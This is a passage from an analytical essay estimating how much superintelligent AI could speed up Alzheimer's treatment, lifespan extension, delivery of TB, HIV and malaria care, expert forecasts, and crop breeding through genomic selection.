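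Choosing better targets would save more time. If each candidate in late trials has a 2 percent chance of working, testing ten at once gives an 18 percent chance of at least one success. If AI raised each candidate's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one success would be 89 percent. These figures hold only if the candidates can fail for different reasons, unlike most Alzheimer's drugs, which for years relied on the same theory and failed together.

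### A possible schedule for Alzheimer's

The table gives a possible timeline for the steps if superintelligent AI arrived at the start of 2028. The dates are illustrative, and both columns assume that the first target is right.

| Step | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers understand the cause well enough to choose a target | End of 2029 | End of 2032 |
| They design a drug and test it in animals | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |
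| First human trials settle safety and dose | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
| A large trial in people with early symptoms ends | End of 2033 | End of 2039 |
| Regulators approve the drug as a treatment | Early 2034 | End of 2040 |
| A trial in healthy people shows whether it prevents the disease | End of 2036 | End of 2047 |

In the fast case, the large treatment trial takes six months to recruit and then follows its patients for 18 months, as long as the lecanemab trial did. The prevention trial starts at the same time and lasts five years. In the slower case, the prevention trial starts only after the treatment trial has succeeded, and it lasts eight years.

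Prevention takes longer because amyloid starts building up 15 to 20 years before symptoms. An earlier prevention trial, A4, tested another anti-amyloid antibody in people who had plaques but no symptoms, and followed them for four and a half years. The drug didn't slow their decline. Including recruitment, A4 took about nine years, from its start in 2014 to its result in 2023.

A good treatment could therefore arrive before Amodei's deadline, but proof of prevention would come just after it even if nothing went wrong. If the large trial showed at the end of 2033 that the target was wrong, a drug for a new target would not reach the same point until the end of 2037. Testing several targets in parallel could avoid that delay. A blood marker that reliably predicted the disease could also shorten the prevention trial. Such markers already exist for amyloid, but researchers would still have to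 show that changing the marker prevents cognitive decline.

Understanding the cause is the least certain step. If existing brain scans, genetic data and stored blood already contain the answer, superintelligent AI might find it in months. If researchers first have to measure what happens in living brains over many years, even the forecast in the slower column may be too optimistic.

### A lifespan of 150

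Amodei's most radical prediction is that life expectancy could double again, to 150 years. He considers this in line with the trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century. Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people, and the longest life on record lasted 122 years. Conventional forecasts show far smaller gains in life expectancy.

The second doubling would be a very different task from the first, much of which came from preventing deaths in childhood, where each child saved gained many decades. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still gives weight to the long trend. In adults, the yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years to life. Cutting it by 95 percent would add about 35 years, raising the average lifespan from 75 to around 110. Reaching 150 this way would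 require the risk at every age to be about 660 times lower than now.

Even curing nearly every disease would therefore not double the lifespan if the body kept wearing out at the same rate. To double it, a treatment would have to slow or reverse the process that makes people more vulnerable each year.

As evidence that this is possible, Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and turtles that live for 200 years. The same percentage gain in people would raise the average lifespan from 75 years to between 94 and 113, and treatments often do less for long-lived animals than for short-lived ones. The long life of some turtles does not show that a drug could make an adult human live as long.

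Amodei suggests that medicine could reach "escape velocity", where each new treatment keeps people alive until the next one arrives. People alive today might then reach 150 without any single treatment that extends life that far. He adds that this may not be biologically possible. Marcus dismisses the idea of doubling the human lifespan within a decade as deluded.

### Why a lifespan trial takes decades

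If a 70-year-old starts taking a drug today, it will take 80 years to find out whether that person reaches 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists could double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without yet knowing they had done so.

A trial can show much sooner that a drug reduces deaths, but this can still take years. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, so that the risk of dying doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. Treated and untreated people start with the same risk. After a year the treated group's risk is only 4 percent lower, and after five years it is 20 percent lower. A trial of 10,000 people aged 70, half of them on a placebo, would take about six and a half years to show a clear difference in deaths. With 10,000 people aged 40, it would take about 13 years, because deaths at that age are rare. A drug that reversed ageing could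 show its effect faster, because the risk would drop soon after treatment began.

Trials finish sooner when they count illnesses as well as deaths. In TAME, a proposed American trial of the diabetes drug metformin, researchers would record new cases of several age-related diseases in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. They still planned for the trial to take about six years.

A drug against ageing would also have to be safer than a cancer drug, because a healthy 40-year-old who would take it for a century has much more to lose than someone dying of cancer.

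### What a reliable biomarker would change

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing. If a blood test could show within a year whether a drug had slowed ageing, researchers could fit nine or ten rounds of trials, instead of one, into a decade. They could drop weak drugs early, combine good ones and adjust the dose.

Scientists already estimate people's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. These "epigenetic clocks" predict the risk of death fairly well across a population. But a drug might change the marks without slowing ageing, much as hair dye makes a person look younger. Amodei therefore asks for a biomarker that developers can improve only by improving what it stands for.

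Such a biomarker would be harder to validate than bone density, because there are no successful human trials of anti-ageing drugs to check it against. Transformer calls the problem circular because AI could help validate biomarkers that make trials faster, but only with data from trials run at today's speed.

Researchers could partly get around this by testing stored blood from old trials of statins or blood pressure drugs, which reduced deaths, to see whether a proposed biomarker had changed in the people who benefited. A change would show that the biomarker responds to better health, though not necessarily to slower ageing. They could also check it in mice and dogs.

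The first direct test in people would still require a long trial. If superintelligent AI arrived in 2028 and a promising drug was ready for a large trial by the start of 2032, the trial of 70-year-olds would produce results in mid-2038. Anyone who took the drug before then would be relying on a biomarker that nobody had yet checked against human deaths.

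## Delivery to patients and what forecasting panels expect

A newly approved treatment lowers deaths only after companies make enough of it, somebody pays for it, clinics provide it and patients agree to take it. These steps can take longer than the trials. Doctors can cure tuberculosis (TB) and malaria and control HIV for decades, yet the three diseases together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023.

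### Why people still die of treatable diseases

The first obstacle to delivering HIV treatment was price. In 1996, researchers reported that a combination of drugs could stop the virus from multiplying, but the treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. Deaths kept rising until about 2004 because the worst-hit countries still had to find the money, train staff and reach patients. Annual deaths have since fallen from about 2 million to about 630,000.

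Newer HIV drugs may reach poor countries sooner. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents infection for six months, received US approval in June 2025 at a list price of more than $28,000 a year. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. If they keep to that schedule, those countries will get the lower price within about two years of US approval, with little contribution from AI.

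For TB, the main problem is finding patients and keeping them in treatment, which usually lasts four to six months. *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (王, 2026) reports World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with TB in 2025 and 1.1 million died. The rate of new cases has fallen by 14 percent since 2015, against a target of 50 percent. *WHO report* (Smith, 2026) identifies costs to patients and their families as a major barrier. Even when the drugs are free, patients lose wages and have to pay for travel to the clinic.

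Malaria programmes had $3.55 billion in 2025, 38 percent of what they needed, according to Xinhua's *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (2026). The disease killed 634,000 people that year, nearly three-quarters of them children under five, although 25 countries are now introducing malaria vaccines. Delays in controlling the disease also give the parasite time to evolve drug resistance. Ten African countries have confirmed or suspected partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the standard treatment, so malaria control needs new drugs as well as better delivery.

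Manufacturing can also delay a vaccine. M72, a TB vaccine for adolescents and adults, is in a phase 3 trial with 20,000 participants. It contains an ingredient that GSK also uses in its shingles vaccine, which earns about $4 billion a year. GSK has declined to spend the roughly $200 million needed to make enough of the ingredient for M72, which would earn far less. In Metaculus' *Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026), the median forecast from 15 of the forecasting platform's most accurate forecasters was that M72 would be licensed in February 2032. Moving production to another manufacturer could delay the rollout by two years or more.

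The same forecasters expect 168 million people to have received M72 before 2040, about 6 percent of the demand that WHO projects for TB vaccines in the 2030s. They see a 34 percent chance that fewer than 200,000 people will have received it, mostly because they see a 28 percent chance that M72 fails or gets no licence before 2040. The dispute over the ingredient is therefore more likely to make the rollout smaller and later than to prevent it.

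Distrust and politics can hold back a treatment even when it is free, as COVID-19 vaccines were. About a fifth of Americans never took one. Gene drives spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes and could stop them from carrying malaria. They first worked in a laboratory in 2011, and the Metaculus forecasters consider the technology essentially ready but don't expect the first release until 2036. Regulators have little to gain from approving a release, and they risk their careers if it goes wrong.

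AI can help with some of this. Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of TB, which is useful in clinics without a radiologist. Better products can also make delivery easier. Vaccine patches with microscopic needles could replace syringes and tolerate heat better, and the forecasters expect the first approval in mid-2032. But AI cannot make a company accept a less profitable product or a government pay for it.

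### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that the main limit on medicine is the size of the world economy, not medical research. They think people will need treatments such as nanomedicine that repairs cells to live past 120, and that these treatments will depend on materials and factories that don't exist yet. They conclude that AI that automated work across the whole economy would help more than AI that only did medical research.

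One of their examples is the MRI scanner, which nobody could have built in 1925 however much they spent on medical research. It needed liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, all of which came from other fields. The other is penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it saved few lives until the 1940s, when wartime industry learned to grow the mould in huge tanks.

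The examples support a narrower claim. With 1925 technology, even an economy ten times the size could not have built an MRI scanner, because the necessary parts had not been invented. Penicillin also required research first, since chemists did not purify enough of it to treat a patient until 1941. American production then rose about 300-fold between 1943 and 1945 because the government directed money and engineers to it, while the economy as a whole grew by less than a tenth.

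The argument is weakest for treatments that already exist. Malaria programmes were about $5.8 billion short in 2025, roughly 0.005 percent of the world's yearly output. The world can afford to close that gap but has chosen not to. Economic growth in the poorest countries would still help, because their governments could then pay for more of their countries' health care themselves.

Medical technology also has an effect of its own. *The Lancet*'s Commission on Investing in Health (CIH 2024) links the adoption of new health technologies to a fall in child mortality of about 2 percent a year, which would compound to 40 percent over 25 years. This is an association, and richer countries can adopt new technologies more easily, so it does not fully separate the effect of technology from that of wealth.

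Barnett and colleagues' argument is stronger for treatments that would need entirely new industries. Even for those, a larger economy would mainly pay for more trials rather than shorten them. The three also have a commercial interest in the argument, because their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering.

### What the panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that makes regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts, mainly from computer science, AI policy, industry and economics. Medicine is not one of the panel's fields of expertise. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests.

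Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked what would happen to health and wealth if AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues define the three paths by what AI can do, not by how widely people use it:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews, but nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human researchers.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. Research teams use automated laboratories to make rapid improvements, though not revolutionary ones.
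- Rapid: AI can surpass the best human minds. It shortens years of research to days, weeks or months and can create cancer cures for individual patients. Robots do household and factory work better than most people.

The rapid path comes close to superintelligent AI, with advanced robots as well. These are the experts' median forecasts, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

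| | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from TB, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term. They blamed poverty and inadequate health systems for the high death toll. Others thought AI might reduce deaths indirectly by making poor regions richer.

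### Turning the medians into speed-up factors

On the slow path, deaths fall by about 1.5 percent a year. At that constant rate, they would take ln(2.5 / 0.5) / 0.0154, or about 105 years, to fall from 2.5 million to 500,000. The rapid path takes 27 years, so it is 3.9 times as fast. Life expectancy on the slow path rises by 6 years over 77 years. At that constant pace, it would take 205 years to gain the 16 years that the rapid path adds by 2100, so the rapid path is 2.7 times as fast.

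Other assumptions give different answers.

| Outcome | Assumed slower pace | Time at that pace | Time on the rapid path | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 deaths | Same percentage fall each year | 105 years | 27 years | 3.9 |
| 500,000 deaths | Same number fewer each year | 64 years | 27 years | 2.4 |
| 500,000 deaths | Same percentage fall, counting only from 2030 | 98 years | 20 years | 4.9 |
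| Life expectancy of 95 | Straight line at the slow path's pace | 205 years | 77 years | 2.7 |
| Life expectancy of 95 | Straight line at the pace of 1946–2023 | 95 years | 77 years | 1.2 |

The third row assumes that deaths follow the slow path until 2030, because the AI wouldn't exist before then. All the rows measure outcomes for whole populations, including delivery, so they are weak evidence of how fast a single drug would arrive. The factors based on the slow path also compare rapid AI progress with slow AI progress, not with a world without AI.

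The baseline for deaths looks reasonable, though slightly pessimistic. TB deaths have fallen by 35 percent since 2015, or about 4 percent a year. If that rate continued and deaths from HIV and malaria stayed at their present level, the three diseases would cause about 1.6 million deaths in 2050, almost the same as the panel's slow forecast. Faster progress against HIV or malaria without advanced AI would reduce the speed-up factor.

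On these three diseases, the panel's forecast is closer to Amodei's than the modest factors suggest. If AI delivered a century of progress between 2030 and 2040, with deaths falling by the slow path's 1.5 percent for each normal year of progress, they would reach about 480,000 by 2040. The panel's median forecast under rapid progress is nearly the same number by 2050.

The gap on ageing is much wider. The panel expects that seventy years after AI surpasses the best human minds, life expectancy will be 95, while Amodei thinks 150 is possible. Even 95 would be a large change. If halving the risk of death at every age adds about eight years, gaining the 16 years needed to reach 95 means cutting the risk to a quarter of today's level.

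The panel's growth forecasts also allow a rough test of the argument about economic size. The median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6 percent in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, compared with 4.4 percent in 2025. If, from 2026 on, these economies grew at 4.4 percent a year on the slow path and 6 percent on the rapid path, they would be 2.8 times as large by 2050 on the slow path and four times as large on the rapid one. If growth alone explained the slow path's fall in deaths, the extra growth would lower the 2050 total from 1.65 million to only about 1.4 million. The experts' rapid-path forecast is 500,000, so they must expect something else to help, such as better treatments or less expensive delivery. Barnett and colleagues would reply that full automation would bring much faster growth than the panel expects.

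### AI's share of new drug sales

In an earlier survey, the panel forecast what share of 2040 sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its developers made significant use of AI in a process that probably would not have happened without AI capabilities developed after 2022. The median expert expected 25 percent, with the top quarter of experts expecting at least 50 percent and the bottom quarter less than 10 percent. The median superforecaster expected 45 percent, an unusual case of superforecasters expecting more from AI than experts did.

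A high share of AI-discovered drugs among approvals would not prove that AI had made drug development faster. If every company used AI to design its molecules but trials took as long as they do now, the share could reach 100 percent while patients waited nearly as long for each drug. A drug that takes 12.5 years to develop and wins approval in 2039 has to start by about 2027, so for such drugs, a forecast of 50 percent is mostly a forecast about how companies will choose and design drugs in the next year or two. No AI-discovered drug had won approval by July 2026.

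### Whether forecasters underestimate medicine too

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

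The errors were largest in mathematics and programming. The table combines Todd's results with forecasts from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75 percent by 2030 (median expert) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
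| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 33 percent by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Economic output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

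The median expert had also given AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. But these forecasts looked only about a year ahead, far less than the decades covered by the panel's health forecasts.

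These mistakes affect the health forecasts mainly through the probability given to each path. The figure of 500,000 deaths already assumes rapid AI progress, so a forecaster who underestimated AI should now consider the rapid path more likely but need not lower that figure. In the panel's first survey, the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. If only the slow and rapid paths were possible, raising the chance of the rapid one from 30 to 70 percent would lower the expected number of deaths in 2050 from about 1.3 million to 850,000.

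The forecast of 500,000 could still be wrong. Forecasters who find superhuman AI hard to imagine may give cautious answers even when told to assume it. Superintelligent AI might design a single-dose TB cure or cheap robots that run rural clinics, which could reduce deaths much further. But the forecasters' record gives less reason to expect a large underestimate here. They came closer on revenue and the wider economy than on mathematics, and malaria deaths depend on budgets and clinics at least as much as on how fast AI can reason.

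Some predictions about medicine have been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as wrong the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. But one famous miss is weak evidence, and the site has settled only five forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also found that, among members of the public with known forecasting records, the less accurate forecasters tended to expect more from AI drug discovery, though the link was weak.

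The panel is therefore more likely to have underestimated AI's effect on target choice and molecule design than on delivery to patients. It also predicted what share of new drug sales would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 and 2030, so the first check on its medical forecasts will come soon.

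## Breeding better crop varieties

Crop breeding also has a testing stage that is hard to shorten. Field trials take about half of the 12 years or more it takes to develop a new wheat variety, because yield depends on the weather and there is only one growing season a year.

### Twelve years of winter wheat

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed* gives the schedule of one public breeding programme.

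| Year | Work | What is left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 600 to 900 crosses in a greenhouse | First-generation seed |
| 2 | Grow the first-generation plants and harvest them | Second-generation seed |
| 3–4 | Grow the mixed offspring where winters are harshest and infect them with stem rust, a fungal disease | 45,000 seed heads |
| 5 | Sow one row from each head | 1,500 to 1,800 lines |
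| 6 | Grow small plots at one site and test the flour | 285 lines |
| 7 | Run yield trials at seven sites and bake bread from the harvest | About 56 lines |
| 8 | Repeat the trials at eight sites | About 25 lines |
| 9–12 | Repeat them every year, add regional and state trials, and multiply the seed | One variety, if it is good enough |

On average, the breeders look at more than 100,000 lines to find one variety, and they test it in more than 100 combinations of site and season. They start a new batch of crosses every year, so they can release varieties much more often than every 12 years. The schedule in the University of Idaho's *Breeding Self-Pollinated Crops* is longer. Wheat breeders there release a variety in year 14, and in year 16 growers produce the certified seed that farmers buy.

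If AI eliminated the first six years of the Nebraska schedule, six years of trials at several sites would remain, so breeding would take half as long. Breeders can already save some of the early years without AI by making doubled haploids. They grow a plant from a cell with one set of chromosomes, then double the set with a chemical. The plant has two identical copies of every gene, so it breeds true at once instead of after several generations. This saves wheat breeders about three years, which would cut the Nebraska schedule from 12 years to nine. The Canadian farm magazine GrainsWest (2024) reports a similar saving of a couple of years out of ten, and notes that the field tests take as long as before.

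### The breeder's equation

A variety that arrives sooner is not necessarily much better than the old one. Breeders calculate the rate of improvement with the breeder's equation:

yearly genetic gain = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic variation ÷ cycle length

- Selection intensity measures how strictly breeders choose. Taking the best 10 of 100 candidates gives 1.75, which means that the chosen plants score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the whole group.
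- Accuracy is the correlation between the breeder's estimate of a plant's genetic value and its true value. A perfect estimate would score 1.
- Genetic variation is the standard deviation of the candidates' true genetic values.
- Cycle length is the breeding cycle in years. It can be much shorter than the time to a finished variety, because a breeder can cross a promising line years before its last trial.

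Suppose the intensity is 1.75, the accuracy is 0.5, the variation is 5 percent of yield and the cycle takes five years. The yearly gain is 1.75 × 0.5 × 5 ÷ 5, or about 0.9 percent. In the table, the variation stays at 5 percent and the other terms change.

| Programme | Intensity | Accuracy | Cycle | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.75 | 0.5 | 5 years | 0.9% |
| Ten times as many candidates | 2.67 | 0.5 | 5 years | 1.3% |
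| Perfect prediction | 1.75 | 1.0 | 5 years | 1.8% |
| Short cycle, weaker prediction | 1.75 | 0.4 | 1 year | 3.5% |
| Short cycle, perfect prediction | 1.75 | 1.0 | 1 year | 8.8% |

Robots and cheap DNA tests can help breeders evaluate more candidates, but evaluating ten times as many increases the annual gain by only about half. Perfect prediction doubles the gain. Shortening the breeding cycle to a year quadruples it, even though the breeder then has less information about each plant. Combining a one-year cycle with perfect prediction would speed up breeding tenfold and achieve a century of progress in a decade, provided that the genetic variation lasted.

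Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, likewise regard shorter cycles as the cheapest and most powerful improvement. They simulated two rice programmes over four years. One tested 1,000 lines in a single four-year cycle and gained 2.2 percent a year. The other tested only 100 lines a year but crossed the best every year, and gained 4.7 percent. It still gained 3.4 percent when they made the yearly tests even less reliable.

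In the 1970s, oat breeders in the United States crossed the best plants every year and raised field yields by 5.4 percent a year, without AI or DNA data. Most public programmes never adopted the method, and those that serve farmers in poorer countries gain well under 1 percent a year. Cobb and colleagues think these programmes could reach at least 2 percent with existing methods, which would more than double the baseline for any forecast about AI.

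### Choosing parents by their DNA

Genomic selection shortens the cycle by removing the field test from most rounds:

1. Breeders grow hundreds or thousands of lines in field trials and read each line's DNA at thousands of positions, called markers.
2. A statistical model estimates how the markers relate to yield.
3. Breeders read the DNA of new seedlings, and the model predicts their yield.
4. Breeders cross the best seedlings as soon as they flower, and repeat the process with the offspring.

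Speed breeding shortens each generation. Long days under lamps make the plants flower early, and breeders harvest the seed before it is fully ripe. Spring wheat, barley and chickpea can go through six generations a year this way. Winter wheat takes longer because it still needs a cold spell. At the International Rice Research Institute, growing quick generations in a greenhouse cut the cost of a true-breeding line from hundreds of dollars to 74 cents.

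Genomic selection and speed breeding complement each other. *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* describes simulations of breeding wheat for resistance to this fungal disease, in which combining the two methods produced faster and larger gains than selection in the field.

In practice the combination produces fewer than six generations a year. Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues managed three or four in *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* (2023). A laboratory has to return the DNA results before the plants flower, and staff have to sow each parent on several dates so that the chosen pairs flower together. Better planning by AI could help with both.

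### Gains in the field

Dreisigacker and colleagues at CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre in Mexico, trained their model on 1,609 wheat lines. They crossed the 60 lines they had chosen in the field, then selected by DNA alone in the greenhouse. Afterwards they grew lines from each cycle next to 17 of the original parents for two years. Average yield rose from 6.88 tonnes per hectare for the parents to 7.73 for the third cycle, or 12.3 percent. The project took five years, so the gain was about 0.17 tonnes per hectare a year (the paper gives 0.187). Earlier studies of CIMMYT wheat had found gains of 0.03 to 0.10 tonnes per hectare a year under irrigation, though over much longer periods and partly at hundreds of sites.

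The two years gave very different results.

| Tonnes per hectare | First year | Second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 6.11 | 7.65 | 6.88 |
| Cycle 1 | 7.58 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Cycle 2 | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.52 |
| Cycle 3 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.73 |

Third-cycle plants yielded 27 percent more than the parents in the first year but only 1 percent more in the second, so most of the average gain comes from one bad year for the parents at a single site. The comparison between cycles 1 and 3 is steadier, and shows yield rising 4.2 percent over two rounds of selection by DNA. At two or three rounds a year, that is still fast, but that rate leaves out the time needed to train the model and turn the plants into finished lines.

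Genomic selection has also had favourable results in maize. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, Zhang, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) completed two breeding cycles a year and report a yield gain of 0.1 tonnes per hectare a year, counted over the four and a half years from the first cross. They also cite drought trials in which genomic selection improved yields three times as fast as conventional breeding.

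### Why the gains shrink

Repeating a breeding experiment shows how much of the gain is due to chance. In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025) ran the same breeding programme twice on a maize landrace, a traditional variety that farmers have kept for generations. They selected for fast early growth instead of yield. The first cycle, which started from lines already tested in the field, raised early plant height by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. In the next two cycles, they selected plants on DNA alone. These cycles each added 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations in one run but made no significant difference in the other.

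The predictions also became less accurate. Before selection, the accuracy for one measure of early height was 0.41. By the second cycle it had fallen to 0.24 in one run and to about zero in the other, where it recovered in the third cycle. Polzer and colleagues suspect that selection and crossing had changed which markers go with which genes. A marker is usually a stretch of DNA near a useful gene rather than the gene itself, so crossing can separate the two. The first round of selection had also probably used up the variation in the genes with the largest effects, which the model predicted best.

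Retraining the model on field results from the first cycle raised its accuracy in the second cycle from 0.24 to 0.39 in one run and from about zero to 0.09 in the other. But field results take at least a season to collect, and until then breeders can keep crossing only with an outdated model.

Selection also reduces genetic variation. When breeders keep only the best few plants, the useful version of a gene eventually spreads to every plant, and breeders can no longer select for it. Because so few plants become parents, other gene versions disappear by chance, including some that would have been useful later. Fast breeding cycles make both happen in fewer years. Predictions from DNA also tend to favour close relatives, which carry many of the same gene versions.

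*Strategies Using Genomic Selection to Increase Genetic Gain in Breeding Programs* reports a 25-year simulation of wheat breeding. Genomic selection left about 66 percent of the genetic variance, and selection in the field left about 90 percent. The breeder's equation uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so these losses would lower the yearly gain by 19 and 5 percent, respectively. The 19 percent loss is modest given how much genomic selection shortens the breeding cycle. In an earlier 40-year simulation, only a third of the variance remained, which would lower the gain by 43 percent.

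The equation is therefore more reliable for the next cycle than for the next 20. *Realized Genetic Gain in Rice*, a review of breeding programmes, also notes that the equation assumes constant terms, but variation usually falls and breeders do not always select equally strictly. Multiplying 3.5 percent by several decades will probably overestimate the gain.

Good management can slow the loss of genetic diversity. In the CIMMYT wheat experiment, diversity held up between the first and third cycles, which Dreisigacker and colleagues attribute to crossing more between families than within them. Breeders can also use software to choose parents that balance the next cycle's gain against the loss of variation. AI should be good at this, since the number of possible pairs is huge and the goal is clear.

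### What AI adds to the predictions

The standard statistical models for genomic selection mostly add up thousands of small genetic effects. Neural networks can also represent interactions, where the effect of one gene depends on another. Dreisigacker and colleagues cite an older wheat study in which three more flexible methods, two of them neural networks, consistently predicted better than the additive ones. But Montesinos-López and colleagues found no clear overall advantage over conventional models when they reviewed deep learning for genomic selection in 2021. Newer AI may do better, but it learns from the same few thousand field-tested lines.

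Raising prediction accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the yearly gain by only a fifth. Better predictions would be worth more where they let breeders skip a field test or select for several cycles without retraining the model.

Yield prediction has the most room for improvement on unfamiliar plants. In the CIMMYT training data, the correlation between predicted and measured yield reached 0.50 within the best family, but it never exceeded 0.30 when the model predicted one family from the others. An AI system that based its predictions on what the genes do, rather than on which markers happened to correlate with high yield, might be able to apply what it learned from one family to another.

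Today AI helps breeders measure plants. Koo writes in *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* that breeders still do this largely by hand, and that it takes up much of the time needed to develop a new variety. According to Seed World's *How AI Accelerates the Crop Breeding Cycle*, an AI system at the University of Illinois used drone images to record flowering in thousands of plots of miscanthus, a perennial grass, nearly nine times faster than people in the field.

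Faster measuring mainly lets breeders assess more plants, since the plants still take as long to flower. It shortens the breeding cycle only where slow measuring keeps breeders from crossing plants in the same season. The Illinois researchers hope to fit measuring, selection and crossing of miscanthus into one season, which could double the pace of breeding. Most wheat trials would gain less time, because breeders can't measure yield before harvest.

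### What the companies promise

Three companies forecast much shorter development times. All of them sell AI-based breeding or seeds, so their forecasts are also advertisements.

Catherine Feuillet, chief scientific officer of the seed company Inari, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that farmers cannot wait 10 to 15 years for better crops and that the timeline "should be five years maximum". Inari uses AI to choose which genes to edit in soybean, maize and wheat. In Agroempresario's *Can AI deliver new crops in just four years?* (2026), Brad Zamft, who heads the Google X spin-off Heritable Agriculture, predicts a new strawberry in supermarkets within four years, for a few million dollars. In 2023, Avalo promised an even shorter timeline. Avalo's simulations of plant genomes could reduce 15 years to two or three, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI helps craft crops that can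 stand up to climate change*.

The next table shows how many seasons would be left for field trials if breeders had plants ready to test after two years, as they do with doubled haploids.

| Company | Promised time | Usual time in the same source | Speed-up factor | Seasons left for trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inari | 5 years at most | 10 to 15 years | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Heritable | 4 years | Not given | Unknown | 2 |
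| Avalo | 2 to 3 years | 15 years | 5 to 7.5 | 0 to 1 |

Inari's goal is the most plausible because it is at the low end of the five to eight years that Fu and colleagues already report for selection with DNA markers, and because gene editing can start from a variety that already performs well. Meeting it would still require halving the number of seasons of multi-site trials used in Nebraska. Feuillet acknowledges that edited plants need field tests like any others, and says that plant scientists have far less data than drug companies do.

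Strawberries are a convenient crop for Heritable because growers multiply them from runners, which are genetic copies of the parent. A breeder can therefore sell copies of a single outstanding plant without first making it breed true. Success with strawberries would be weak evidence that the same approach would work for wheat. Avalo's timetable leaves almost no time for trials, so simulations would have to replace them.

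None of these forecasts includes an example of a variety already on sale that was developed that quickly. Avalo's forecast is the easiest to check, because a project that began in 2023 should have produced a variety by the end of 2026. Convincing evidence would be a registered variety with a documented date for the first cross or edit, and yields from independent trials over several years. A quick release alone would not be enough, because a company can save time by testing less.

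The CIMMYT wheat experiment shows how less testing can mislead breeders. After the first year alone, they would have concluded that the third cycle yielded 27 percent more than the parents. More sites would have helped, but trials in a single dry summer show only how the lines perform in dry summers, even with a hundred sites. Breeders can fit two seasons into a year by growing crops in both hemispheres, though the weather and diseases may not match those at home.

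Heritable's approach is a "digital twin", a computer model that simulates plant growth using real soil and weather data. In an afternoon, such a model could test a new crop line against the past 50 years of weather. Breeders could check the model's predictions more easily than drug developers can check those of their own models, because seed companies and universities have decades of crop trial records. Lines with new combinations of genes would be the hardest to predict.

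### Fifteen times faster, twice the gain

A large time saving in one step of crop breeding can bring a much smaller benefit to farmers. In HortiDaily's *A look at how AI is rewriting crop genetics*, Mike Graham, head of breeding at Bayer, one of the world's largest seed companies, says that new methods, including AI, make a breeding cycle up to 15 times shorter, take two years off product development and will double the rate of genetic gain in 2030.

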